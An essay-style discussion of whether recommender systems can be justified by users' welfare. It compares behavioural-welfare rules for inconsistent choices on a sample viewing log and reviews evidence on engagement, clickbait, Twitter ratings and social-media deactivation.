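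### Do recommender systems have a normative foundation?

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, think that the whole field has neglected these questions. According to them, researchers commonly say that recommender systems estimate users' preferences and use them to recommend good items. This description of the technology is also a moral justification. It implies that the systems are good because they improve users' welfare, measured by preference satisfaction.

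They argue that this justification is badly underdeveloped and defective. Recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, so most of it lacks an explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. Instead, they say, it relies loosely on old economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have undermined. They question, on several connected grounds, whether these systems have genuine information about welfare-relevant preferences at all, and their topics include self-fulfilling predictions and feedback loops. They propose a research programme that would bring together several disciplines to give recommender systems a proper theory of welfare.

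Designers could answer that they have already moved on. *Why Do Recommenders Recommend?* describes a shift in research from technical optimisation towards the role of recommender systems in society. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites an evaluation framework by Pu and colleagues that covers users' confidence in their decisions and how good they think the recommendations are, neither of which shows up in clicks. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) acknowledges that designers must still make consequential normative choices when they use methods for combining people's preferences.

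This answers a charge of ignorance better than the charge Khosrowi and Beck actually make. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* itself reports that click-through rates and similar measures still dominate the evaluation of recommenders. Work that explicitly aims at welfare can have the same gap. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes using price information to build systems that maximise welfare instead of clicks. It acknowledges relying on Luce's axiom, which assumes that adding a third option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the first two. A more realistic assumption would improve the model of how users choose, but it wouldn't show whether they choose what is good for them.

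A better reply for designers is to adopt the evidential view. They don't need a complete theory of welfare to recommend films. Adults usually choose films for their own enjoyment, have watched many before, and soon find out whether they like one. If the two conditions hold well enough in a given setting, satisfying preferences there probably does people some good. An experiment supports part of this. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) elicited people's preferences and then gave them choices with the help of personalised algorithms. When the algorithm optimised for the user's utility alone, people chose options with a higher expected value.

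The reply answers the strongest version of the charge, that recommenders can't have a coherent justification. It doesn't establish the general claim that Khosrowi and Beck criticise, because the conditions have to hold for particular users and products. Evidence that adults choose films well isn't evidence that children choose videos well or that adults choose health insurance well. Schleef's result also concerns an experiment in which the researcher knew the preferences beforehand and could build an algorithm that served only them, whereas a commercial service has to infer them and has its own revenue to consider.

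Designers who take this route would also have to change how they score their systems. A standard accuracy measure would lower a recommender's score for ranking the cheaper health plan above the dominated one an employee later chose, even though the cheaper plan would have saved her money.

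## Judging welfare when a person's choices conflict

The user who watches documentaries in the early evening and short clips late at night may be well informed and choosing for herself both times. Her choices still conflict, so a service can't find out what is good for her just by deferring to them. Behavioural welfare economists try to judge people's welfare in such cases, where the choice depends on a frame, which is a feature of the situation that changes the choice without changing the options.

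The time of day may be more than a frame here, since the same documentary might be a pleasure at six and a chore at eleven. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen that varied the time of choosing and the time of delivery separately. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Today's hunger seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week.

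In the viewing log, the time of choosing is also the time of watching, because the user watches a programme as soon as she picks it. The service could separate the two by asking her at six what she wants to watch at eleven, and at eleven what she wants to watch at six the next day. If she always picks documentaries for early viewing and clips for late viewing, whenever she is asked, her preferences are compatible. But if she picks documentaries for both times when asked at six, and clips for both times when asked at eleven, the service has contradictory instructions for the same evening and needs a rule for deciding between them.

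### Ranking only what she never reverses

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule in 2007 and developed it in 2009. Option $x$ ranks above option $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

$$x \mathrel{\bar P} y \quad \text{exactly when she never picks } y \text{ from a menu that contains } x.$$

The user picked clips over the documentary 100 times and the documentary over clips 50 times, so the rule ranks neither above the other.

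Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains that an economist should first discard any choices that are clearly mistakes and apply the rule only to the rest. Discarding a frame can produce a ranking, but the ranking depends on which frame is discarded. If the user always picked the documentary early and the clips late, discarding the late-night choices would put the documentary first, and discarding the early-evening ones would put the clips first. In the actual log, the early-evening choices include 10 for clips, so the service would have to discard those as mistakes too before it could rank the documentary first.

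Bernheim later gave a test for mistakes, which Thoma sets out. A choice is a mistake if it rests on a view of the options that conflicts with information the person has, and if she would have chosen differently without that error. Tiredness alone doesn't meet this test. But suppose the user picks clips because she expects to watch for ten minutes, although her history shows she usually watches for ninety. If she would have picked the documentary had she remembered this, the service can discard her choice of clips.

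The rule produces a circular welfare ranking for someone who picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, but never sees all three together. Once she chooses from all three, any choice breaks the cycle. If she picks X, for example, Z no longer ranks above X, because she has chosen X when Z was available. Bernheim and Rangel proved that their ranking contains no cycles as long as the data include every possible menu. A service that shows each user a few dozen titles from a catalogue of thousands will never have such data.

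### Why define welfare by choice at all?

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues that choices can't reveal a person's well-being without further assumptions that are hard to justify. In one example, someone splits a prize equally with a partner to avoid feeling guilty, but might be happier if a third party imposed a split in his favour. Asking him whether he wants that split imposed wouldn't reveal this, because he would still be responsible for saying yes.

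The problem arises even if choices are perfectly consistent. In a model that Bernheim adapts from Gul and Pesendorfer, a person's well-being depends on how good the chosen option is for her, $f$, minus the guilt of passing over something more virtuous:

$$u = f(\text{chosen}) - \alpha\left[\max_{\text{available}} g - g(\text{chosen})\right].$$

Here $g$ is how virtuous an option is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the guilt. Suppose another viewer has $f = 2$ and $g = 1$ for documentaries, $f = 5$ and $g = 0$ for clips, and $\alpha = 10$. If both are available, the documentary gives her 2 and the clips give her $5 - 10 = -5$, so she picks the documentary every time. If only the clips are available, she has nothing to feel guilty about and gets 5. She would be better off if the service didn't offer documentaries, but we couldn't tell that from her choices.

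Bernheim responds by defining welfare directly by choice. He suggests that deferring to choice might be justified because choices are good proxies for well-being, because general deference leads to better government, or because choice matters in itself.

### Counting swaps

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose a rule that almost always gives a complete ranking. For any candidate ranking, they look at each choice and count the available options that rank above the chosen one. Each of these would have to swap places with the chosen option for the ranking to explain the choice. The best ranking is the one that needs the fewest swaps. If $s(M, c)$ is the share of the data in which the person picks $c$ from menu $M$, the swaps index is

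$$I = \min_P \sum_{(M,c)} s(M,c)\,\big|\{x \in M : x \mathrel{P} c\}\big|.$$

Ranking the documentary first requires one swap for each choice of clips, or 100 in total. Ranking the clips first requires only 50, so the method selects that ranking. The index is 50/150, or 1/3, which indicates high inconsistency because the index cannot exceed 1/2 with two options. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend more caution in judging welfare when the index is high.

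When there are only two options, the rule ranks them the same way as a score fitted to the pooled log, so its ranking also reverses if the user starts opening the service mostly in the early evening.

Counting swaps can even contradict the Bernheim–Rangel rule. With numbers filled in, one of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples looks like this:

| Menu | Choice | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary, drama | Documentary | 45 |
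| Drama, clips | Drama | 45 |
| Documentary, drama, clips | Drama | 5 |
| Documentary, clips | Clips | 5 |

The ranking with the fewest swaps is documentary, drama, clips, which needs 10. Every other ranking needs at least 45. But this user never picks the documentary when clips are available, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks clips above the documentary based on ten choices. Their rule compares two options using only menus that contain both, while the swaps index also uses the 90 choices that link them through the drama. So although their rule often leaves options unranked, it can still rank them on little evidence.

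Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that their method recovers a person's true preferences if, for every pair of options, she picks the better one more often than the worse one across the menus that contain both. Several standard models of error satisfy this condition. In one of them, a person picks her favourite more than half the time and otherwise picks at random. The condition can fail if she often overlooks good options, as may well happen in a catalogue of thousands. Lu and Netzer extend the result to ordinary consumer purchases, where they find that some models of interest violate the corresponding condition.

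To rely on the theorem in the viewing log case, a service would already need to know whether the user truly prefers documentaries or clips, which is what the method is meant to infer. If she prefers documentaries, she has picked the worse option two-thirds of the time, and the theorem doesn't apply. If she prefers clips, the theorem applies and the method is right.

Like GARP, the index is neutral between options. Apesteguia and Ballester show that it is the only index, up to a choice of scale, that satisfies seven properties, including that relabelling the options doesn't change its value. They also describe a more general version that drops neutrality, but a designer who uses it has to decide how the options should differ.

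### Purifying the choices

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors in reasoning, which Hausman calls preference purification. As Infante and colleagues define it, the economist treats choices that violate reasonable assumptions about rationality as mistakes, reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on if her reasoning hadn't been distorted, and measures her welfare by how far those preferences are satisfied.

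If the service treats the late-night choices as errors caused by tiredness, 40 choices of the documentary and 10 of the clips remain, so it ranks the documentary first. If it treats the early-evening choices as the errors, 90 choices of the clips and 10 of the documentary remain, so it ranks the clips first. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the service can't tell from the log alone which choices were errors.

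Purification can also lead a system to do something its user has consistently refused. Thoma describes a method by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker that estimates how a person weighs losses and probabilities, removes the parts they consider biased, and calculates what she would choose by expected utility. Suppose an investor turns down an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 because losses count double for her. Her valuation is

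$$0.5 \times 150 - 0.5 \times 2 \times 100 = -25.$$

Without the double weight, the bet's value is $75 - 50 = +25$, so an assistant acting on her purified preferences would accept it. Accepting benefits her if the double weight is a mistake, but harms her if she would suffer twice as much from the loss.

Requiring consistency doesn't determine which of two conflicting choices is the mistake. Infante and colleagues cite an experiment in which students given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but $7.12 could be too high or $3.12 too low.

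They make the same point with the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires

$$0.11\,u(500{,}000) > 0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000),$$

and the second requires the opposite. A financial assistant that maximises expected utility has to overrule such a client on one of the two choices, and expected utility theory doesn't determine which.

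Welfare is much easier to judge in some cases. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake. An economist can rank those tariffs by price without asking how the customer sees them, but nobody has a comparable ranking of documentaries and clips.

### Ranking menus instead of options

Robert Sugden, who wrote the critique of purification with Infante and Lecouteux, has given up ranking options by how good they are for a person. Under his opportunity criterion, as Thoma explains it, a person's position improves when she can choose everything she could before and something more. A service that offers both documentaries and clips therefore does better than one that offers only one of them. The criterion doesn't rank the documentary against the clips, so when applied to the log, it implies that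 the service should keep both available and let her choose at each hour.

This avoids deciding which of a person's choices are mistakes. In Sugden's account, a responsible person treats her past, present and future choices as her own, even those she would now prefer to have made differently. But a larger menu doesn't always increase well-being. The guilty viewer's well-being falls from 5 to 2 when the service adds documentaries to a menu of clips.

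Sugden's criterion also gives a recommender too little guidance. Both programmes are already in the catalogue, and the service has to decide which to put at the top of the screen. The order may well affect which one she watches, but it doesn't change what she can watch. A feature that lets her block clips after eleven is also a difficult case, because it adds an option in the early evening and removes one at night. The criterion is more useful for criticising a service that hides or removes what its model predicts a user won't want.

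### Four verdicts on one log

| Rule | Verdict on the log | What a designer accepts by using it |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule, with no choices discarded | Documentary and clips unranked | Where her choices conflict, the system has no basis for calling either option better for her |
| Swaps index | Clips first | She picks what is better for her more often than not, over whatever mix of hours the log contains |
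| Purification, with late-night choices treated as errors | Documentary first | Tiredness distorts her judgement, and nothing comparable does so in the early evening |
| Sugden's opportunity criterion | No ranking, both stay available | The service is responsible for what she can choose, and she is responsible for what she picks |

More data of the same kind wouldn't change any of these verdicts. Other evidence, such as how she feels while watching, could help, but a designer would still have to decide how much weight to give it relative to her choices.

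### Is there a rational agent inside?

In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that purification treats a person as if she were a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices. They think this picture is mistaken, and they say no economist believes it literally. But they object that purification relies on it by assuming that a person who stopped making errors would have preferences that no longer depended on the frame.

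They argue that psychology does not support this assumption. When tired, the user may focus on how relaxing the clips are, and when rested, on how interesting the documentary is. The same theory of attention explains both choices, and calling one an error adds nothing to the explanation.

A defender of purification could answer that a choice can be an error even if psychology explains it in the same way as a correct one. The same theory of memory might explain why a child gets one sum right and another wrong, yet the second answer is still wrong. But arithmetic has a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the child, and Infante and colleagues object that behavioural welfare economists haven't supplied one for preferences. They describe what can impair correct reasoning, such as limited attention or self-control, without describing the reasoning itself. And even someone who reasoned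 perfectly might find that her reasons didn't settle which option was better. If so, a choice that varies with the frame isn't evidence of error.

Hausman replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent. He considered a man, whom Infante and colleagues call Joe, who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thought these facts about the real Joe were enough to show that health matters more to him than the pleasure of sweets, so we can infer that he would prefer fruit to cake if he reasoned well.

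In their rejoinder, Infante and colleagues add that Joe cares about his health but also values small pleasures and thinks life should include some spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but if he had brought too little money to buy it, he would have regretted having to eat fruit when he was in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which of these moments represents his true self doesn't help if his answer also depends on where he is when asked.

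The rejoinder is convincing about this version of Joe, but there are probably people like Hausman's version too. A video service could find out which kind of user it has by asking her about the previous night's viewing, both in the early evening and late at night, and about documentaries as well as clips. If she regrets the clips whenever it asks, and never regrets the documentaries, the service has a good reason to rank the documentary first. This reasoning doesn't require an inner agent, because the actual user makes the same judgement in every frame. If she regrets clips at six and documentaries at eleven, her regrets conflict in the same way as her choices, and the service has learned nothing about which choices to follow.

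### Tidying up a person's attitudes

Purified preferences can also be defined without assuming anything about how people reason, including that they have an inner agent or a psychological shell. John Broome treats rationality partly as a matter of whether a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however she came to have them. Her purified preferences could then be those of an imaginary version of her whose attitudes fit together but who is otherwise as similar to her as possible.

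Suppose the user intends to get enough sleep, believes that this requires avoiding clips late at night, knows that she can avoid them, and intends to watch them anyway. She could resolve the conflict by giving up either the intention to watch clips or the intention to get enough sleep. Either way she changes one intention, so it is hard to see why one version of her should count as closer to the real user than the other.

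To decide between them, the service needs information from outside her attitudes, such as the fact that sleep is generally good for people. Someone who holds the evidential view can use that fact as a tiebreaker. Someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfying preferences will find using it harder to justify, because the preferences of both tidied-up versions of the user have an equal claim to be hers.

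This account is better than the one Infante and colleagues attack because it clearly defines purified preferences. It also shows how little coherence contributes. Coherence requires the user's attitudes as a whole to fit together, and she can achieve that either by going to bed or by no longer caring about sleep.

### Leaving some conflicts unresolved

Thoma agrees with much of the criticism of purification, but thinks Bernheim and Rangel's rule survives it. She argues that defenders of purified preferences face a dilemma. If these preferences are already in a person's mind, then every inconsistent choice goes against that person's own better judgement, which is psychologically implausible. If they are only the preferences the person would have under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. For example, Thoma imagines that she would no longer want to read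 or learn if she knew all publicly available information, but that wouldn't show that reading is of no interest to her as she is.

Thoma suggests starting from more basic desires about features of the options. The user might want to learn, relax and get some sleep. She forms an overall preference between the documentary and the clips only when she has to choose, by weighing these desires. Her desires may be too vague to fix a single correct weighting. In that case, choosing the documentary at six and the clips at eleven may both be permissible ways to balance the same desires, and it may be indeterminate which is better for her.

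This interpretation justifies Bernheim and Rangel's rule in leaving the two programmes unranked. It also explains why choices that never vary are informative, since they suggest that one option is better on any reasonable weighting. But that inference depends on how many frames the service has tried. If a user only ever opens the service at midnight, its data may show that she never picks a documentary, and the rule would then rank clips as unambiguously better for her, even if she would pick a documentary earlier in the day.

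Thoma also considers that a perfectly rational person might settle on one weighting and stick to it, perhaps to avoid being exploited through a series of trades. She points out that if the person chose the weighting arbitrarily, her consistent choices still wouldn't show that one option was better for her. For example, the user might toss a coin once and watch clips every night from then on, which would make her choices more consistent without making the clips any better for her.

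Thoma's approach is anti-paternalist in that it defers to a person's own ends. But it allows an economist, or an AI that corrects biases, to overrule the person's choice of means when they have clearly made a mistake. Thoma acknowledges that this is also a kind of paternalism, and that some of the reasons for respecting people's ends may also be reasons for respecting their choice of means.

### The values behind a rule

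Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that economists have no agreed way to infer welfare from conflicting choices and should be explicit about the values they rely on. They define three:

- *Normative individualism*: an option can be better for a person only if she would choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if she would choose it in every context.
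- *Normative context-independence*: which option is better for her doesn't vary with the context.
- *Consumer sovereignty*: in each context, the option she would choose is the better one for her.

If people's choices never varied with the context, anyone who accepted normative individualism would also have to accept consumer sovereignty and context-independence. Traditional welfare economists could therefore ignore the differences between these values. A designer working from the viewing log can't, because the viewer's choices vary with the hour. If her usual choice at each hour counts as her preference, consumer sovereignty implies that the documentary is better in the early evening and the clips are better late at night. Context-independence requires one ranking for both times but doesn't determine which. Normative individualism permits either ranking, because she sometimes chooses each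 programme.

Purification treats some choices as errors, so it gives up consumer sovereignty. Sugden keeps it but gives up context-independence. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the conflict by ranking only the pairs of options on which a person's choices agree. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev regard individualism as arguably the most desirable of the three values and warn that economists may violate it if they define welfare in advance. They propose consumer autonomy, a weaker version of consumer sovereignty that respects people's choices but allows for errors.

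Individualism is a controversial value. The woman who applies only for cleaning jobs does so because employers have rejected her for everything else. If she would choose cleaning over office work in every context, individualism implies that cleaning is better for her. A defender might reply that the contexts should include one in which employers had treated her fairly, and that she would choose differently there. That is sensible, but it makes the verdict depend on which contexts the economist includes.

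The economist also has to decide which influences on a choice count as context. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev define context as whatever affects a choice but is irrelevant to how good the options are for the person. A thumbnail of a shocked face is probably context. Tiredness may not be, because it can affect how much somebody enjoys a documentary. The user might disagree with the designer about either, and her log doesn't record her opinion.

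### Making learned preferences coherent

A designer who gives every programme a single score has answered some of these questions, perhaps without noticing. The scores rank programmes the same way at all hours, so the designer has assumed context-independence. Any two scores are also either different or equal, so two programmes can be ranked or tied but never unranked.

A tied score is a poor substitute for leaving two options unranked. Suppose the documentary and the clips both score 5, and the service then releases the documentary with slightly sharper pictures. The improved version should score a little more than 5, which ranks it above the clips at every hour. But the user will probably still pick clips on most late nights. When her desires are too vague to rank two options, a small improvement to one needn't make it the better choice, and a single score can't represent that.

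The designer also has to decide which choices to fit the model to. A model fitted to the whole log ranks the clips first, while one fitted only to the early-evening choices ranks the documentary first. Either ranking would pass a coherence test, so passing is no evidence that the designer used the right choices.

Giving the model a separate ranking for each time of day avoids forcing a user's choices into one order. If the service treats the top option at each hour as the best one for the user, it has adopted consumer sovereignty. That may be reasonable for films, but it is harder to defend for a gambling app whose customer sets a spending limit every morning and tries to remove it every night.

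The choice of rule matters only for some recommendations. Suppose the catalogue also contains a quiz show that the user never picks, at any hour, when the documentary or the clips are available. Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the swaps index, and purification with either set of choices treated as errors all rank it below both programmes. Only the opportunity criterion gives a reason to keep it in the catalogue. A company could therefore run its log through several rules and report where they agree. Where they disagree, as on the documentary and the clips, it would have to name the rule it used and defend that rule's assumptions.

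## Checking learned preferences against how users fare

If a user's choices don't show whether documentaries or short clips are better for her, a service can look for other evidence. It can ask how she feels while watching, ask her the next day whether she is glad she watched, or survey her about her life as a whole. It can also take the product away from randomly selected users and compare them with the rest. Any of these could show that a recommender isn't helping its users, even if its predictions are consistent and accurate.

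### Four measures and their weaknesses

Experienced utility is the quality of the experience an option brings, as distinct from the utility that economists infer from a person's choosing it. The idea goes back to Bentham, and Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin revived it in 1997. In its simplest form, a researcher records how good or bad a person feels at each moment, $m(t)$, and adds this up over the whole episode:

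$$\text{experienced utility} = \int_0^T m(t)\,dt.$$

Suppose the service asks the user every ten minutes how she feels, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 10 is excellent. During an hour-long documentary she answers 5 each time, for a total of 30. During ninety minutes of clips she answers 8, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, for a total of 32. The total for the clips is slightly higher, but they took half an hour longer. If she would have spent that half hour reading in bed at a steady 3, the evening with the documentary comes to 39. So the service can't compare the documentary with the clips without knowing what she would have done with the extra half hour.

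Asking viewers how they feel every ten minutes also makes a film less enjoyable, so one alternative is to predict their feelings from the content. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) collected rankings of how pleasant people found more than 26,000 videos and trained models to give each video a pleasantness score. They propose this kind of prediction as an improvement on watch time, but warn that their annotations don't capture individual reactions and discourage using them in deployed products. A pleasantness score also leaves out whatever else matters to a person, such as having learned something, and only hedonists about welfare can accept that omission.

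Later endorsement is easier to collect. The service asks a viewer the next morning whether she is glad she watched. Her answer can reflect what she learned and how tired she is, but it relies on memory. The colonoscopy patients in Redelmeier and Kahneman's study judged the procedure largely by its worst and last moments, and a viewer might similarly rate a dull evening highly because it ended with a very funny clip. The question also misses people who have already left the service.

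Life-satisfaction surveys are poor at detecting the effect of any one thing, because they cover everything a person cares about and because people's standards adapt to their circumstances. Suppose a product changes average satisfaction by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is a typical distance between a person's answer and the average. An experiment would need about 4,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance threshold. For an effect of 0.5 SD, it would need 63 in each.

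Randomly assigning some people to stop using a product shows how it affects them, whereas a correlation between use and happiness may arise because unhappy people use the product more. But the experiment tests the whole product, so it doesn't show which part is responsible. If people feel better without a social network, the cause might be its ranking algorithm, its advertisements or their friends' posts.

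### Long sessions and two selves

Measures like these are needed because engagement may not be a reliable sign of benefit. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how this can be so even for a platform that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

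In their model, every user has two selves. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and the model counts only system 2's utility as the user's. Content has three properties:

- value, $\bar v$, is the average benefit of an item to system 2 while it is still interested;
- span, $q$, is the probability after each item that system 2 wants another;
- moreishness, $p$, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which then moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

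Each item also costs the user $W$, the benefit she would have got from spending that time elsewhere.

A session has two phases. Until system 2 has had enough, the user watches $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net benefit of $\bar v - W$. After that, system 1 may keep her watching for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs her $W$ and gives her nothing. Her expected utility $S$ and the expected number of items $T$ are therefore

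$$S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all, and both numbers are zero.

Suppose that $\bar v = 3$ and $W = 1$, and that the platform tries several versions of its feed.

| Version of the feed | Span $q$ | Moreishness $p$ | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
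| More that interests her | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes raise the average session from 5 items to 9. One nearly doubles her utility and the other cuts it by 40%, but the platform can't tell from average session length which change it has made. If it keeps increasing moreishness because engagement keeps rising, the average session peaks at 15 items at $p = 10/11$, where her utility is exactly zero. If moreishness rises any further, she abruptly quits, having looked until then like one of the platform's most enthusiastic users.

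Some moreishness can benefit her, because content that appeals to system 1 may also be more enjoyable for system 2. If value rises with moreishness as $\bar v = 3 + 0.8p$, her utility increases from 10 at $p = 0$ to 11 at $p = 0.5$, then falls. The platform would still see engagement rise until about $p = 0.93$, where her utility reaches zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement gives users less utility than the best content for them, it must be either more moreish than that content, or longer in span but lower in value. The second case can happen without any problem of self-control. Someone who wants to fix a tap might find a short guide with $\bar v = 6$ and $q = 0.5$, watch 2 items on average and gain 10. With a drawn-out series with $\bar v = 2$ and $q = 0.8$, she would watch 5 items on average and gain 5. If nothing on the platform is very moreish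 and everything has roughly the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

A platform can't see these properties directly, but it can use surveys to help estimate them. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content probably has high value and high moreishness. The platform can also ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In the "harder to stop" version, the user wanted 5 items and watched 9, so she regrets 4. Minimising regret would be a bad goal, though, because a user who never opens the app has no regret.

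Break reminders can be added to the model by making one item in ten a break with no value and no moreishness, but the same span as the rest. In the feed with $p = 0.9$, these breaks lower the average session from 14 items to about 9 and raise her utility from 1 to about 4.2. In the original feed, where she had no trouble stopping, they lower her utility from 10 to 8.5.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes from the start that system 2, the forward-looking self, defines the user's welfare. Infante and colleagues' criticism of purification applies here too, since someone's forward-looking self might be too strict about an evening spent watching clips. But the model's point about engagement holds even if system 2 is sometimes wrong, as long as people watch some items without benefiting from them.

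### When creators respond to the ranking

The model above treats the supply of content as fixed, but creators adapt to whatever a platform rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations. They can put effort into quality, which users like, or into tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but the tricks take less effort. Users in the model ignore any content that would leave them worse off than doing something else.

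In one version of the model, a user's utility is her baseline enjoyment of effortless content plus its quality minus its tricks, and engagement is quality plus tricks. Suppose the baseline is 1 and tricks take no effort to add. A creator who invests nothing in quality can add 1 unit of tricks before the user leaves, and one who invests 0.5 can add 1.5. If the platform recommends the most engaging content, creators who want to be recommended will add as many tricks as they can, so users end up with a utility of 0 whatever the quality. If the platform instead picks at random from everything users would accept, neither tricks nor quality improves a creator's chances, so creators invest in neither and users get the baseline of 1.

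Immorlica and colleagues prove more generally that engagement-based ranking leaves users strictly worse off than random recommendation if all users are identical, tricks take creators less effort than quality, and users get some benefit even from effortless content. If users get no benefit from effortless content, both methods leave them with zero welfare. With two types of user who differ in how well they tolerate tricks, either method can leave users better off.

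The theorem compares the content that creators would make under each method once they have fully adapted, so it is better read as a warning about tests that hold the content fixed. A two-week trial may show users getting more of what they like, and miss the change in what creators produce over the following year. The theorem does not imply that an existing service should shuffle its catalogue. A real catalogue contains thousands of things that a given user has no interest in, some in languages she may not speak, and identical users would not need personalisation.

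The evidence for the model itself is thin. The model predicts that content with more tricks will also have more quality, because creators need quality to keep users from leaving. Immorlica and colleagues checked this on survey data about Twitter, using the apparent anger of a tweet's author as a proxy for tricks and the number of favourites as a proxy for quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-based feed. Favourites are also a doubtful measure of quality, since they are a form of engagement and an angry post may get many of them.

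### What Twitter users said they wanted

The survey data came from a project that compared the ranking on Twitter (now X) with what users said about it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, how it made them feel, and, if it was political, how it affected their view of the other side.

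Internal experiments at Twitter had already shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one. On the assumption that use reveals preference, users preferred it. Their own ratings agreed only faintly:

| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
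| Wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 SD |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 SD |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 SD |
| Reader feels angry, political tweets | +0.37 SD |
| Reader's view of the political out-group | −0.17 SD |

The algorithm chose political tweets that its users wanted less than the ones they would have seen without it. An overall satisfaction score would not have shown this, because the average across all tweets was slightly positive. A hedonist also could not easily judge the algorithm from the table, since it made people both happier and angrier.

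The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many of them. The study also tested the algorithm at only one point in time, and the algorithm has since changed. Milli and colleagues cite a longer experiment, a 2023 study by Guess and others, which changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and found no significant effect on their hostility towards the other party between two weeks and three months later. That result is a reason for caution about inferring a cumulative effect on someone's life from ratings of individual tweets, though it doesn't contradict the ratings themselves.

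### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The best evidence on effects over weeks comes from an experiment that paid people to stay off social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. It offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Because both groups were offered a break, everyone knew they were in a study about leaving social media, which reduced the risk that people would report feeling better just because they thought they should.

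After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks. The group that left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on an index of the three answers. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 SD, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the 61 outcomes they had planned to test across the wider project. Exploratory analysis suggested that the benefit of leaving Facebook was mainly among people over 35, and the benefit of leaving Instagram mainly among women under 25.

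These effects are small. An improvement of 0.06 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Allcott and colleagues compare it with an average gain of 0.27 SD from psychological interventions. Still, daily Facebook users felt slightly better without it, even though its algorithm had presumably learned to keep them interested.

The two theoretical models can't explain this as they stand. In both, users avoid anything that would leave them worse off on average, so taking it away could never help them. Perhaps people misjudge how an app will make them feel. Or perhaps they know, and use it anyway to hear from their friends or follow the news. Someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences could say that these users gave up something worth having in exchange for $150 and a slightly better mood.

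The result also depends on what people used instead of Facebook and Instagram. Phone data showed that they moved most of the time they saved on Facebook, and all of the time they saved on Instagram, to other apps. If those other apps also rank by engagement, the experiment compares one personalised feed with another and provides little evidence about life without personalised feeds.

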